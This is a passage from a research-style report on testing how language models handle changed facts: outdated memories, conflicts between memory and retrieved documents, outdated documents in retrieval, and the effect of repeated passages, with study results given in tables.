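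The same effect can hide outdated answers. If a model gives the current prime minister a probability of 30% and each of three predecessors 20%, the current one is more likely than any single predecessor, but a model sampling from these probabilities will name a former prime minister 60% of the time. A test should therefore count all earlier values as outdated, not just the most recent of them.

The paper also argues that training tends to filter out errors the model cannot predict, but that a coherent set of false statements would survive. Outdated facts are coherent in this sense. The old map of Vietnam is as consistent as the new one, so there is no reason to expect training to filter it out.

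### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

A model with a training cutoff in December 2023 may reflect the world of 2019 better than that of 2023. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues measured this by giving a model dated versions of the same texts and checking which version it predicted best. The date of that version is the model's *effective cutoff*.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, extended the method to newer models. Across 13 models, the effective cutoff came six to 63 months before the stated one. For Llama-3.1-8B it was May 2019, although the stated cutoff is December 2023.

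The main reason is that most pages in a web crawl from 2023 were written earlier. The crawl may also include many near-identical copies of an old article, while the latest version has had little time to spread. In the training data for OLMo 2, which also has a cutoff of December 2023, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second.

The effective cutoff depends on what one measures. The same 13 models switched from the past to the present tense at a year that was, on average, within ten months of the stated cutoff. A model's choice of tense can therefore reflect a fairly recent date even when its memory of most articles best matches an old version.

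Models also answer questions about recent facts less accurately. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) asked three models who had won a prize, phrasing the question without a date, with the word "recently" and with a year. With all three phrasings, scores were lower for events of 2023 and 2024, probably because these years were close to the models' training cutoffs.

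A tester should report results separately for changes that happened years before the cutoff and changes from the last few months before it. If a model with a stated cutoff in July 2026 fails to identify Péter Magyar as Hungary's prime minister, a post he took that May, its training data may have contained too little text about the change for the model to learn it.

### When the model has both answers

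Repetition can favour an old answer over a new one only if the model has learned both. Hossain and colleagues, whose definition of parametric temporal conflict covers this case, looked for it in 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. The changes came from Wikidata and covered heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The researchers included a change only if the old holder had served at least 180 days and any gap or overlap between the two holders lasted no more than 60 days.

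They tested four open *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. For each office, they compared the average log-probability per token that each model gave to the old and new names, using both the plain and the dated question.

| Model | Old name preferred, all records | New name recoverable, all records | Conflicts, recoverable records | Conflicts that a short date prefix resolves |
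|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% of 101 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% of 248 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% of 481 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% of 596 |

Each column has its own denominator. Out of every 1,000 records, Llama preferred the old name in 540 and could recover the new name in 661. Of those 661, 68 were true conflicts. The date prefix resolved 55 of the 68, which is 81% of the true conflicts but only 5.5% of all records, or about a tenth of the cases in which Llama preferred the old name.

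The figures of 53% to 54% are not stale-answer rates either, because a model with no information about an office would still have to favor one of the two names, and about half the time it would favor the old one. For many of these records, the models probably had little information about either person.

The 61% to 81% also needs care because Hossain and colleagues counted a record as a conflict only if a question beginning with "As of" and a date had already made the model prefer the new name. The date prefix, "In" and a date, was a shorter form of the same hint. Its success shows that the effect persists when the hint is reworded, but not how often a date would help with questions that weren't selected this way.

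The effect on all records was much smaller. With the "As of" question, the share of records in which the model preferred the new name rose from 46.0% to 50.5% for Llama and from 47.0% to 47.5% for the smallest model. The published rates also imply that the date made some answers worse. It switched Llama from the old name to the new one on 7.3% of records and from the new name to the old one on about 2.8%.

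Hossain and colleagues used *activation patching* to find where in the network the preference arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the model on the dated question and saved one layer's numbers at the last word. They then ran it on the plain question, replaced the numbers at the same point with the saved ones, and let the model continue. If the model now preferred the new name, the saved numbers contained enough information to change the answer.

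At the most effective layer, the patch flipped 72% to 85% of the conflicts, depending on the model. It did almost nothing in about the first 60% of the layers and worked about equally well across a band of six to 14 later ones. This is good evidence that the new name was available in the model's weights, since the patch added no text to the plain question. Which layer worked best is less informative, because in Llama it was the last one, where replacing the numbers comes close to replacing the answer itself.

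In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues tested whether any change would have the same effect. They took the average change that a date causes and added it to the numbers for the plain question. This flipped 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. So the direction of the change matters, although random changes also flip a fair number of answers.

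All these experiments score two names that the tester supplies. When the models wrote their own answers to questions with known conflicts, they often gave no name, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." With the date prefix, they wrote the new name only 1% to 15% of the time. Probabilities can reveal traces of a fact that are missing from a model's written answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), later training left a model unable to answer questions about some facts, but a median of 69% of the original gain in their probability remained. Written answers matter more than these probabilities for judging a working system.

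Each model needs its own test because no ready-made list of conflicts exists. The four models had 1,287 conflicts between them, but only six records were conflicts for all four. A classifier built to detect conflicts from a model's internal numbers did little better than chance.

### An experiment that would settle the question of frequency

Hossain and colleagues suggest that models answer with old names because those names appeared more often in training, but they test this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They don't count how often the old and new names appear in the training text. The conflicts they found were most common for heads of state, who get a lot of press coverage, but this is true of both old and new officeholders.

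A decisive experiment would control the training text. Researchers could invent several thousand towns, each with one change of mayor, and train a small model from scratch on dated articles about them. Each new mayor would appear in 20 articles, and each old mayor in 20, 200 or 2,000, depending on the town. Unrelated text would keep the total amount of training the same.

The researchers would then ask who the mayor is, with and without a date. If repetition is responsible, the model will name the old mayor more often as the number of old articles rises, even for towns where its answer to the dated question shows it has learned the new one. A well-calibrated model would answer almost the same way with 200 old articles as with 2,000, because the extra ones only confirm who was mayor in the past.

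Researchers would also need to train the model twice, once with the articles in date order and once with them shuffled. Otherwise they could not tell whether the model was more likely to name the new mayor because the articles about that mayor came last. Gottesman and colleagues have published most of the necessary tools, including models of up to a billion weights and a record of which people and places appear at each step of their training. Until someone runs such an experiment, frequency remains the most plausible, though unproven, explanation for why models give old answers.

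### Ask plainly, ask with a date, compare

A tester can find out which changed facts a model gets wrong without knowing the cause. The basic procedure is to ask each question twice, once without a date and once with one, in separate conversations with search switched off. The date must be one on which the new value was still correct.

| Plain question | Dated question | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
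| New | New | The model has learned the change and uses it |
| Old | New | The model has learned the change but prefers the old answer, so a date may be enough |
| Old | Old | The model has not learned the change or cannot recall it, so it needs a document or new weights |
| New | Old | The answer is unstable or a guess, so the tester should repeat both questions |

The questions should be open-ended. Phan and Nguyen cite an earlier test set, evolveQA, on which models often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one without the list.

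A third question, with a date before the change, checks whether the model uses the date. If it also names Magyar for July 2025, its answer does not reflect when he took office. The tester should also add dates to questions about facts that have not changed. If many of the answers change, the model is treating the date as a hint that the fact is different. Phan and Nguyen set limits for this effect in advance. Mentioning the reform could not change accuracy by ten points or more for places that had stayed in the same province, and it could not raise accuracy by 15 points or more in models that had not learned of the reform.

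Some providers add the current date to a model's instructions, so the model may receive more than the plain question. GPT-5.5, which Phan and Nguyen used through a reseller, gave the correct date in all seven of their checks. Testers can detect this by asking the model for today's date before the test. They should also record whether the model reasons before answering, because several models in the same study did so even though Phan and Nguyen had asked the provider to switch reasoning off.

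The number of separate changes matters more than the number of questions. Phan and Nguyen's 80 places came from only 24 former provinces, and a model that knows where one ward of a province went probably knows about the others too. They calculate that a score of zero out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

Suppose a tester asks about 200 changes, and the model gives the old answer to 90 of the plain questions. The stale-answer rate is 45%. If the model gives the new answer in 30 of those 90 cases when the question includes a date, adding a date might lower the rate to 30%.

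## Testing whether one document overrides what the model remembers

Supplying a new fact in a document helps only if the model follows the document when it conflicts with the model's parametric memory. But a model that readily follows documents will also follow outdated ones, so a useful test has to include both current and outdated documents.

### The basic experiment

The tester first asks a question without providing any documents and records the model's answer. The tester then puts one document supporting a different answer into the prompt, asks again, and records whether the new answer matches the remembered one, the document's, or neither. For example, when asked who Hungary's prime minister is, a model with a 2025 training cutoff would presumably name Viktor Orbán at first. If it names Péter Magyar after receiving a June 2026 article about his government, the document has overridden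 its memory.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised such results in a *memorization ratio*:

remembered answers / (remembered answers + document's answers)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the model's memory nor the document. If a model gives the remembered answer 20 times in 100, the document's answer 40 times and some other answer 40 times, its ratio is 20 out of 60, or 33%, even though it followed the document less than half the time. Reporting all three shares is safer.

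A changed answer does not prove that the document's content caused the change. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested ChatGPT on questions it had answered consistently from memory. When the only passage in the prompt was irrelevant, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. The test therefore needs a third run with an irrelevant document, to measure how many answers change merely because the model was given a document.

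### Two early results that seemed to clash

Longpre and colleagues made their conflicting documents with a program that replaced the answer everywhere in a passage with another name of the same type, which produced sentences such as "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". They tested versions of T5, an early language model, that they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and counted how often it still gave that answer after the swap. They did not run a closed-book test, in which a model answers without a passage.

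The result depended heavily on the training questions. A model trained on ordinary search questions went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. Many of the other answers matched neither name. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) puts the overall figure at about 47%. The memorization ratio also rose as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights, which suggested that the problem would get worse.

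Two years later, Xie and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. According to Jeripity Venkata, models in their single-document test followed the document about 96% of the time. The procedure had more steps:

1. The model answered a question from memory and wrote out the background that supported its answer.
2. A program picked a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT wrote a new passage in support of it.
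3. Another model checked that each passage really supported its answer.
4. The researchers showed the model its own background text and dropped the question if its answer changed, since such an answer was not a firm memory.
5. The model received only the new passage and chose between the remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on name-swapped passages, and the models mostly kept their remembered answers. One passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The models and questions were the same, so most of the difference from the results with freshly written passages must come from how the documents were made. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer that a freshly written passage doesn't contain.

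Coherence may be only part of the explanation, because a new passage can also be longer and state its claim more often. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models they tested more likely to give the false answer. But in some models, unrelated text had much the same effect. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same text made false answers less common in several newer models.

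Real reports of a changed fact are coherent, so the later result is the better guide to them. But like the swapped passages, they often mention the old answer. An article about Magyar's first weeks in office will probably name Orbán. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues that used real documents. In that study, models updated their answers more reliably than in artificial tests, but were more likely to keep the remembered answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

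### Plausibility, strength of memory and the task

Sun and colleagues varied the task and the plausibility of the document separately. They asked the model each question in several ways to find an answer it gave consistently. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

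In one task, the model was instructed to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. In the reverse task, the model had to answer from the passage alone, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory implausibly than when the two agreed. So it could not fully ignore a document or fully rely on one. Copying a sentence from the passage was the only task in which the conflict hardly mattered.

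An outdated report is usually plausible because it was once true. A model that rejects absurd claims may therefore still treat a 2023 article about Prime Minister Orbán as current.

The strength of the memory also matters, but less consistently. Only 17 of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested clearly tended to keep remembered answers about often-mentioned countries, and Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed no such tendency. Larger models kept their remembered answers more often on average, partly because the smallest ones had never learned some of the facts and so had no remembered answer to keep.

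The wording of the question can matter more than all of this. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false claim in the prompt but replaced a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of answers that came from memory changed by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. A result from one prompt template is therefore weak evidence about a system that uses another, so testers should use the exact prompt that the system will use.

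### The three-regimes account

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies disagree because they mix three situations, and that a different factor dominates in each:

- The model receives one document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
- The model has already given its remembered answer, and then receives a document that contradicts it. The strength of the memory matters most.
- The prompt says which source to use. The instruction matters most.

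Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions about stable facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The third situation used 100 questions and two opposite instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
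|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

After GPT-5.5 had answered a question (second column), it switched to the false answer for 95% of obscure facts but only 71% of well-known ones. If an assistant names Orbán from memory and then searches, the article about Magyar may have less effect than it would have had before that answer, so it is probably better to search first.

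The figures in the first column overstate how easily a document overrides knowledge. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false sentences contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. When the prompt only restated Llama's earlier answer, Llama accepted the false sentence for 83% of the facts it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5, both figures were about 98%.

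The account is useful for sorting past experiments, but it predicts less than its name suggests. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the document, so the claim about the first situation still rests on the earlier studies. It is also unclear which tests belong to the second situation. Telling GPT-5.5 "You said" followed by its earlier answer had almost no effect, and the drop appeared only when the earlier answer was a real turn in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the weaker version may belong to the first situation, but if a test is classified by its result, the account cannot predict that result.

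It also doesn't explain why instructions work so much better in one study than in another. In Jeripity Venkata's study, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge, yet GPT-5.2 got two-thirds of its answers wrong in a similar task by Sun and colleagues. Besides testing different models, the studies used different documents. Sun and colleagues used real passages, while Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence with a warning that the document might contain errors.

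For this report, the largest gap in the account is that it doesn't cover whether a model should follow a document, only whether it does. The experiment used only stable facts and false documents, so it didn't test what models do when facts have changed.

### Are changing facts harder or easier to overwrite?

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether changeable facts are harder to override than stable ones. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović et al.) found that a passage was less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time than about stable ones. If that is right, retrieval works worst for the facts people most need it for. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al.) found that changeable facts were easier to overwrite.

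Fierro and colleagues took facts that a model already answered correctly and confidently, and replaced each answer with another of the same kind. Their prompts began with "Imagine that", stated the altered fact, and then repeated it without the answer for the model to complete. Llama 2 gave the new answer for 73% of changeable facts and 57% of facts with a single permanent answer. Five of the six models gave the new answer more often for changeable facts, and the original LLaMA showed the reverse. The prompt is an odd test of updating because, after "Imagine that", a model can give the new answer without treating the statement as true.

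DYNAMICQA used short Wikipedia passages with the answer swapped for a different one. Its main score measured how much the passage shifted the probabilities of the model's possible answers, whereas Fierro and colleagues counted how often the answer changed. The disagreement could therefore have come from differences in the facts, the prompts or the scoring.

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies and got the same results as the originals. They then applied each study's method to the other's facts. To do so, they converted questions into sentences to complete, and had a language model write passages for the MuLan facts. The results for Llama 2 Chat show what happened:

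| Facts from | Method from | Stable facts: followed the new text | Changing facts: followed the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA | DYNAMICQA | 73% | 58% |
| DYNAMICQA | MuLan | 44% | 27% |
| MuLan | DYNAMICQA | 70% | 80% |
| MuLan | MuLan | 39% | 52% |

For this model, changing facts are harder to overwrite in both DYNAMICQA rows and easier in both MuLan rows, so the direction depends on the set of facts and not on the method. The other models mostly show the same pattern, although one of the four that Dey and colleagues tested with MuLan's method on DYNAMICQA's facts showed almost no difference.

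The way DYNAMICQA identified changing facts probably explains much of this. It counted edits on Wikipedia, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changing facts had an edit count of two, just one more than the stable facts. Such an edit may only correct a mistake or add a synonym. The set also includes questions about who directed a film, which doesn't change. MuLan chose kinds of facts that do change, such as the team a footballer plays for, so its result is more relevant to changed facts.

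That result does not hold for every model. Dey and colleagues ran MuLan's test on three sizes of Gemma 3. Changing facts were ten points easier to overwrite in the model with 4 billion weights, but the difference was under one point in the models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights. Dey and colleagues regard the question as open, but there is no good evidence that changing facts are harder to overwrite.

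If they do turn out to be easier, a model that readily replaces Orbán with Magyar after one new article may just as readily make the mistake of replacing Magyar with Orbán after one old article. Neither study tested this, because both used invented replacements rather than real earlier values.

### When the document is the outdated one

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses real earlier values, taken from 317 reversals of official advice or rules. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal example, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each reversal has a current answer, a superseded one, and official sources for both.

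Ahmed and colleagues first asked the model each question without a document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and counted how many answers were no longer correct. The document was a single line with the words "Retrieved documentation from", a year, and the old recommendation. It accurately reported what the advice had been.

This line overturned 30% of 53 correct medical answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of 51 from Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt gave no instruction about how to use it. When the prompt also told the model to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction overturned 19 more answers and restored none. The higher rates partly measure instruction-following. Many operators write such an instruction to make a model use new documents, but it also makes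 the model use old ones.

Labels can be similarly harmful. Calling the outdated document "most current" raised the rate for Qwen from 37% to 61% even without the instruction, but made little difference for Llama. A system that presents every search result as the latest information could therefore make more errors.

For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models current medical documents with the same instruction to follow them. The next table shows how often the current documents corrected a wrong answer and how often the outdated ones overturned a correct answer.

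| Model | Wrong answers corrected by a current document | Correct answers overturned by an outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 36 | 39 of 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 33 | 37 of 56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32 of 32 | 47 of 55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23 of 23 | 58 of 64 |

Current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers and turned no correct answer into a wrong one, so the damage came from the outdated content, not the mere presence of a document. The models followed outdated documents somewhat less often than current ones, but this doesn't show that they noticed the dates, because the two columns cover different questions and a model may be less likely to change an answer it has learned well. In a separate experiment, changing only the date in the prompt had little effect, although the two large models nearly always switched once the prompt stated when the old advice had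 stopped applying.

An operator can use these counts to estimate how up to date a document store has to be. Suppose a system retrieves one medical document for each question. With Llama-3.1-70B, current documents could correct 23 wrong answers, and outdated ones could spoil 58 correct ones. Retrieval then improves accuracy only if more than 58/(58 + 23), or about 72%, of the retrieved documents are current. For Qwen2.5-7B, which answered fewer questions correctly from memory, the threshold is about 53%. Both thresholds assume that outdated documents correct no wrong answers and are retrieved equally often for questions the model can and cannot answer from memory.

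The more questions a model answers correctly from memory, the more answers outdated documents can overturn. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, and one outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. If the model missed the other four questions in the set and current documents corrected them all, about 95% of the retrieved documents would have to be current before retrieval improved its accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues do not give the wording of the prompt for this test, so an instruction to follow the document may account for many of the overturned answers.

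GPT-5.5 kept far more of its answers in other fields. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two samples are very small. The smaller models' results also varied by field. With no instruction, outdated documents outside medicine overturned 15% to 17% of Llama's correct answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen's. The three-regimes account does not predict these differences or explain why one document overturned only about a third of the two small models' medical answers.

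Asking the models whether a document was outdated was not a reliable safeguard. Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical documents "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated documents "uncertain" and only one "superseded". When a separate prompt told the models to follow the document, Llama still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions whose document it had labelled superseded, and Qwen to 36 of the 49 whose document it had labelled uncertain.

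Recent models tend to follow a single fluent document even when it contradicts what they remember. There are exceptions: GPT-5.5 kept 34 of its 46 correct legal answers, and a single instruction made it reject nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences. Models keep their remembered answers, as is commonly claimed, only under some conditions, such as when a passage contains leftover clues to the original answer or when the model has already answered the question in the same conversation. For changed facts, the main problem is that models follow current and outdated documents for much the same reasons.

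A test should therefore report both the share of wrong answers that current documents correct and the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturn. Both rates would be 100% for a model that always followed the document and zero for one that never did, so only the gap between the two rates shows whether a model distinguishes current documents from outdated ones.

Using another model to score the answers needs care. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as a judge, sometimes marked an answer wrong because it contradicted GPT-4o's own memory, even though it matched the answer key. A judge trained before May 2026 might mark "Magyar" wrong for the same reason. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human marker was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge both the current and the outdated answer and asked which one each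 response matched. It agreed with the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses.

### How training sets the balance

How a model balances memory against documents depends partly on its original training text. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial text so that they could control its properties. Models learned to use both sources well only when facts recurred within a document, documents contradicted themselves to a moderate degree, and some facts were much more common than others. Developers usually try to remove these features, so cleaning up training data too thoroughly could leave a model worse at handling conflicts between memory and documents.

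Training a base model to be an assistant can make it rely more or less on what it remembers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that this training lowered the share of remembered answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and by five points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. An operator who replaces one assistant with another, even another version of the same model, should repeat the test.

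Developers can also train a model to favor the document over what it remembers. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the models almost stopped giving the remembered answer, and their scores on unfamiliar kinds of questions rose by 4% to 7%. But the passage is always right in this training, so the model learns to follow every document, including outdated ones.

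Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, might seem able to teach a more selective habit. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how it changes the weight of old knowledge against new evidence. They trained small models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. In a share *v* of cases, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A working key still fails one time in five, so after *k* failures the chance that the lock has changed is

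v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

If locks change in 5% of cases, the chance that a lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With only one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once that chance passes 44%. The models had learned from games by a player who switched to the hammer with these same probabilities, and they chose it 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models more often made the better choice in both cases, keeping the old rule after one failure and dropping it after two.

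This worked only if the models already switched often enough for the training to reward it. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the models became even less likely to try it. The training compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and the models can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches and wins. A run had an even chance of learning to switch if it was expected to include about 35 such groups. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

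The figure of 35 will not carry over to a commercial assistant, because the models had at most 85 million weights and their evidence was a failed action rather than a document. The same mechanism could still affect an assistant. If nearly all the documents in its training are current, it will seldom be rewarded for keeping its own answer when a document is outdated, and more training of the same kind may make it less likely to do so.

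## Testing many old documents against one new document

A search for a fact that has changed usually returns several documents, and most of them may give the old answer. The number of old documents should hardly matter, because they describe how things were before the change. Testing with many documents is meant to show whether a model weighs the evidence or just picks the most common answer.

### One outdated passage beside a current one

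Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a test of 96,124 questions from changes in Wikipedia between June and November 2024. Each month they compared the newest snapshot with the one before it:

1. A program compared the two versions of each article. Over the five months it collected 3.7 million pairs of altered sentences.
2. Simple rules discarded about three-quarters of the pairs, such as those in which an editor had only corrected the spelling or replaced a pronoun with a name.
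3. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs, kept about one in seven of the rest.
4. A larger model wrote a question for each remaining pair, with a current and an outdated answer, and then checked the result.

The answer to one question, who is Master of the Horse in the British royal household, changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde in June 2024. But an edit can come long after the change it records. In another question, the median income in Otago, New Zealand, rises from $30,000 to $39,100 in a single month, presumably because an editor replaced an old census figure.

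A correct answer scores 1, "unsure" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so a model that gets 81% of the questions right and 14% wrong scores 67%. A guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Wrong answers include invented ones as well as outdated ones, so their share doesn't measure how often a model gives outdated answers.

Ouyang and colleagues gave the models one passage with the current answer and added other passages. The table compares two kinds of three-passage prompts. In one, both added passages are on a similar topic but don't contain an answer, and in the other, one of the added passages is outdated.

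| Model | Score without an outdated passage | Score with one | Wrong answers without | Wrong answers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 67% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 48% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73% | 35% | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 63% | 4% | 15% |

A single outdated passage lowered every score by more than 20 points, even though the prompt always included the current answer, gave the date of each passage, and told the model to use the most recent information. Outdated and current passages often appear together in practice. When Ouyang and colleagues searched a store of old and new articles without favoring recent ones, the first five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%.

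Outdated passages did even more harm when the current one was missing. With no documents, Llama 3.1 70B answered "Unsure" to 62% of the questions and got 29% wrong. With an outdated passage and an off-topic one, it answered "Unsure" to only 5% and got 83% wrong. Qwen's share of wrong answers rose from 2% to 71%. This is probably because the models had little information without documents and followed the instruction to answer "Unsure", whereas an outdated passage gave them a complete answer to the question.

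Llama's share of correct answers rose slightly when it received the outdated passage, from 9% to 12%, and Qwen's rose from 1% to 8%. A test that measured only accuracy would therefore have missed the damage, which appears only if the tester counts wrong answers separately from refusals.

The order of the passages also made a large difference, but the better order depended on the model. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84% with the current passage first and 61% with it last, while Qwen scored 8% with it first and 62% with it last. An order chosen to suit one model may therefore lower another model's score.

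HoH uses real changes, so it is good evidence that models handle a mix of current and outdated documents badly. But each prompt contained at most one outdated passage, so the results can't show whether ten would do more harm than one.

### Does the larger side win?

In 2023, Xie and colleagues, whose single-document test appears in the previous section, also varied how many passages supported the model's remembered answer and how many supported a different one. The table gives each model's memorization ratio, which is higher when the model gives its remembered answer more often.

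| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages for the other answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 63% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 86% | 91% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both models usually chose the side with more passages, but they also favored the remembered answer. GPT-4 gave the remembered answer half the time even when the passages supporting it were outnumbered two to one. When a fact has changed, the remembered answer is often the old one, so models may favor old documents both because there are more of them and because they match the model's memory. This is an inference, because the conflicts were mostly invented and did not involve change over time.

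The number of documents can have a smaller effect. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one to three. When a system put all the documents into one prompt, its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because it more often left out the answer with a single document. If a system did this with a changed fact, it would leave out the new answer.

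A model can be right to follow the majority. If a fact cannot change and the documents are independent, three documents are better evidence than one. To show that a model is only counting documents, an experiment has to add documents that contain no new information.

### Saying the same thing again

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The model first answered without documents, then received up to ten documents that opposed its answer. These came from different web pages in one condition and were paraphrases of a single document in the other.

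Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its answer in 63.7% of cases with distinct documents and in 75.6% with paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases, by six to nine percentage points. With only one or two documents, however, distinct ones were more effective at changing the answer, at least for Llama 3.1 70B. When Gemini changed its answer, it took an average of 1.4 distinct documents or 2.2 paraphrases.

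The comparison may favor paraphrases. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, while another model could write as many paraphrases as the test required. Many of the web documents were also weak evidence, according to the study's ratings. The safer conclusion is that rewording one document can be about as persuasive as adding new ones.

Repetition mattered less when the prompt already contained one document from each side, and models changed their answers less often. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents had more influence than paraphrases, but some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. The mixed prompt is closer to a search that returns both old and new reports, so the results from one-sided prompts may overstate the problem. But Naphade removed all dates and sources from the documents, so the models had no direct way to tell which was newer or more reliable.

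Restating a claim within a single document can also make a model more likely to accept it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, gave models short passages with invented answers to common search questions. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 50% of the time when the passage stated the new answer once, 17% when it repeated the same sentence three times, and 11% when it stated the answer in three different ways. With three sentences that added supporting detail, GPT-4 still kept its remembered answer 40% of the time. ChatGPT hardly responded to exact repetition but did respond to paraphrases.

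Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on arithmetic, logic and science problems and found that the combined effect of successive messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. They also found that a message was more persuasive if the model already considered its answer likely. When a fact has changed, old documents often have this advantage.

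### When repetition outweighs a credible source

An obvious defence against repetition is to judge a claim by its source instead of by how many documents repeat it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this with 13 open models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or thing. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and named different sources. The model had to choose between the two versions.

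Without repetition, 11 of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences changed.

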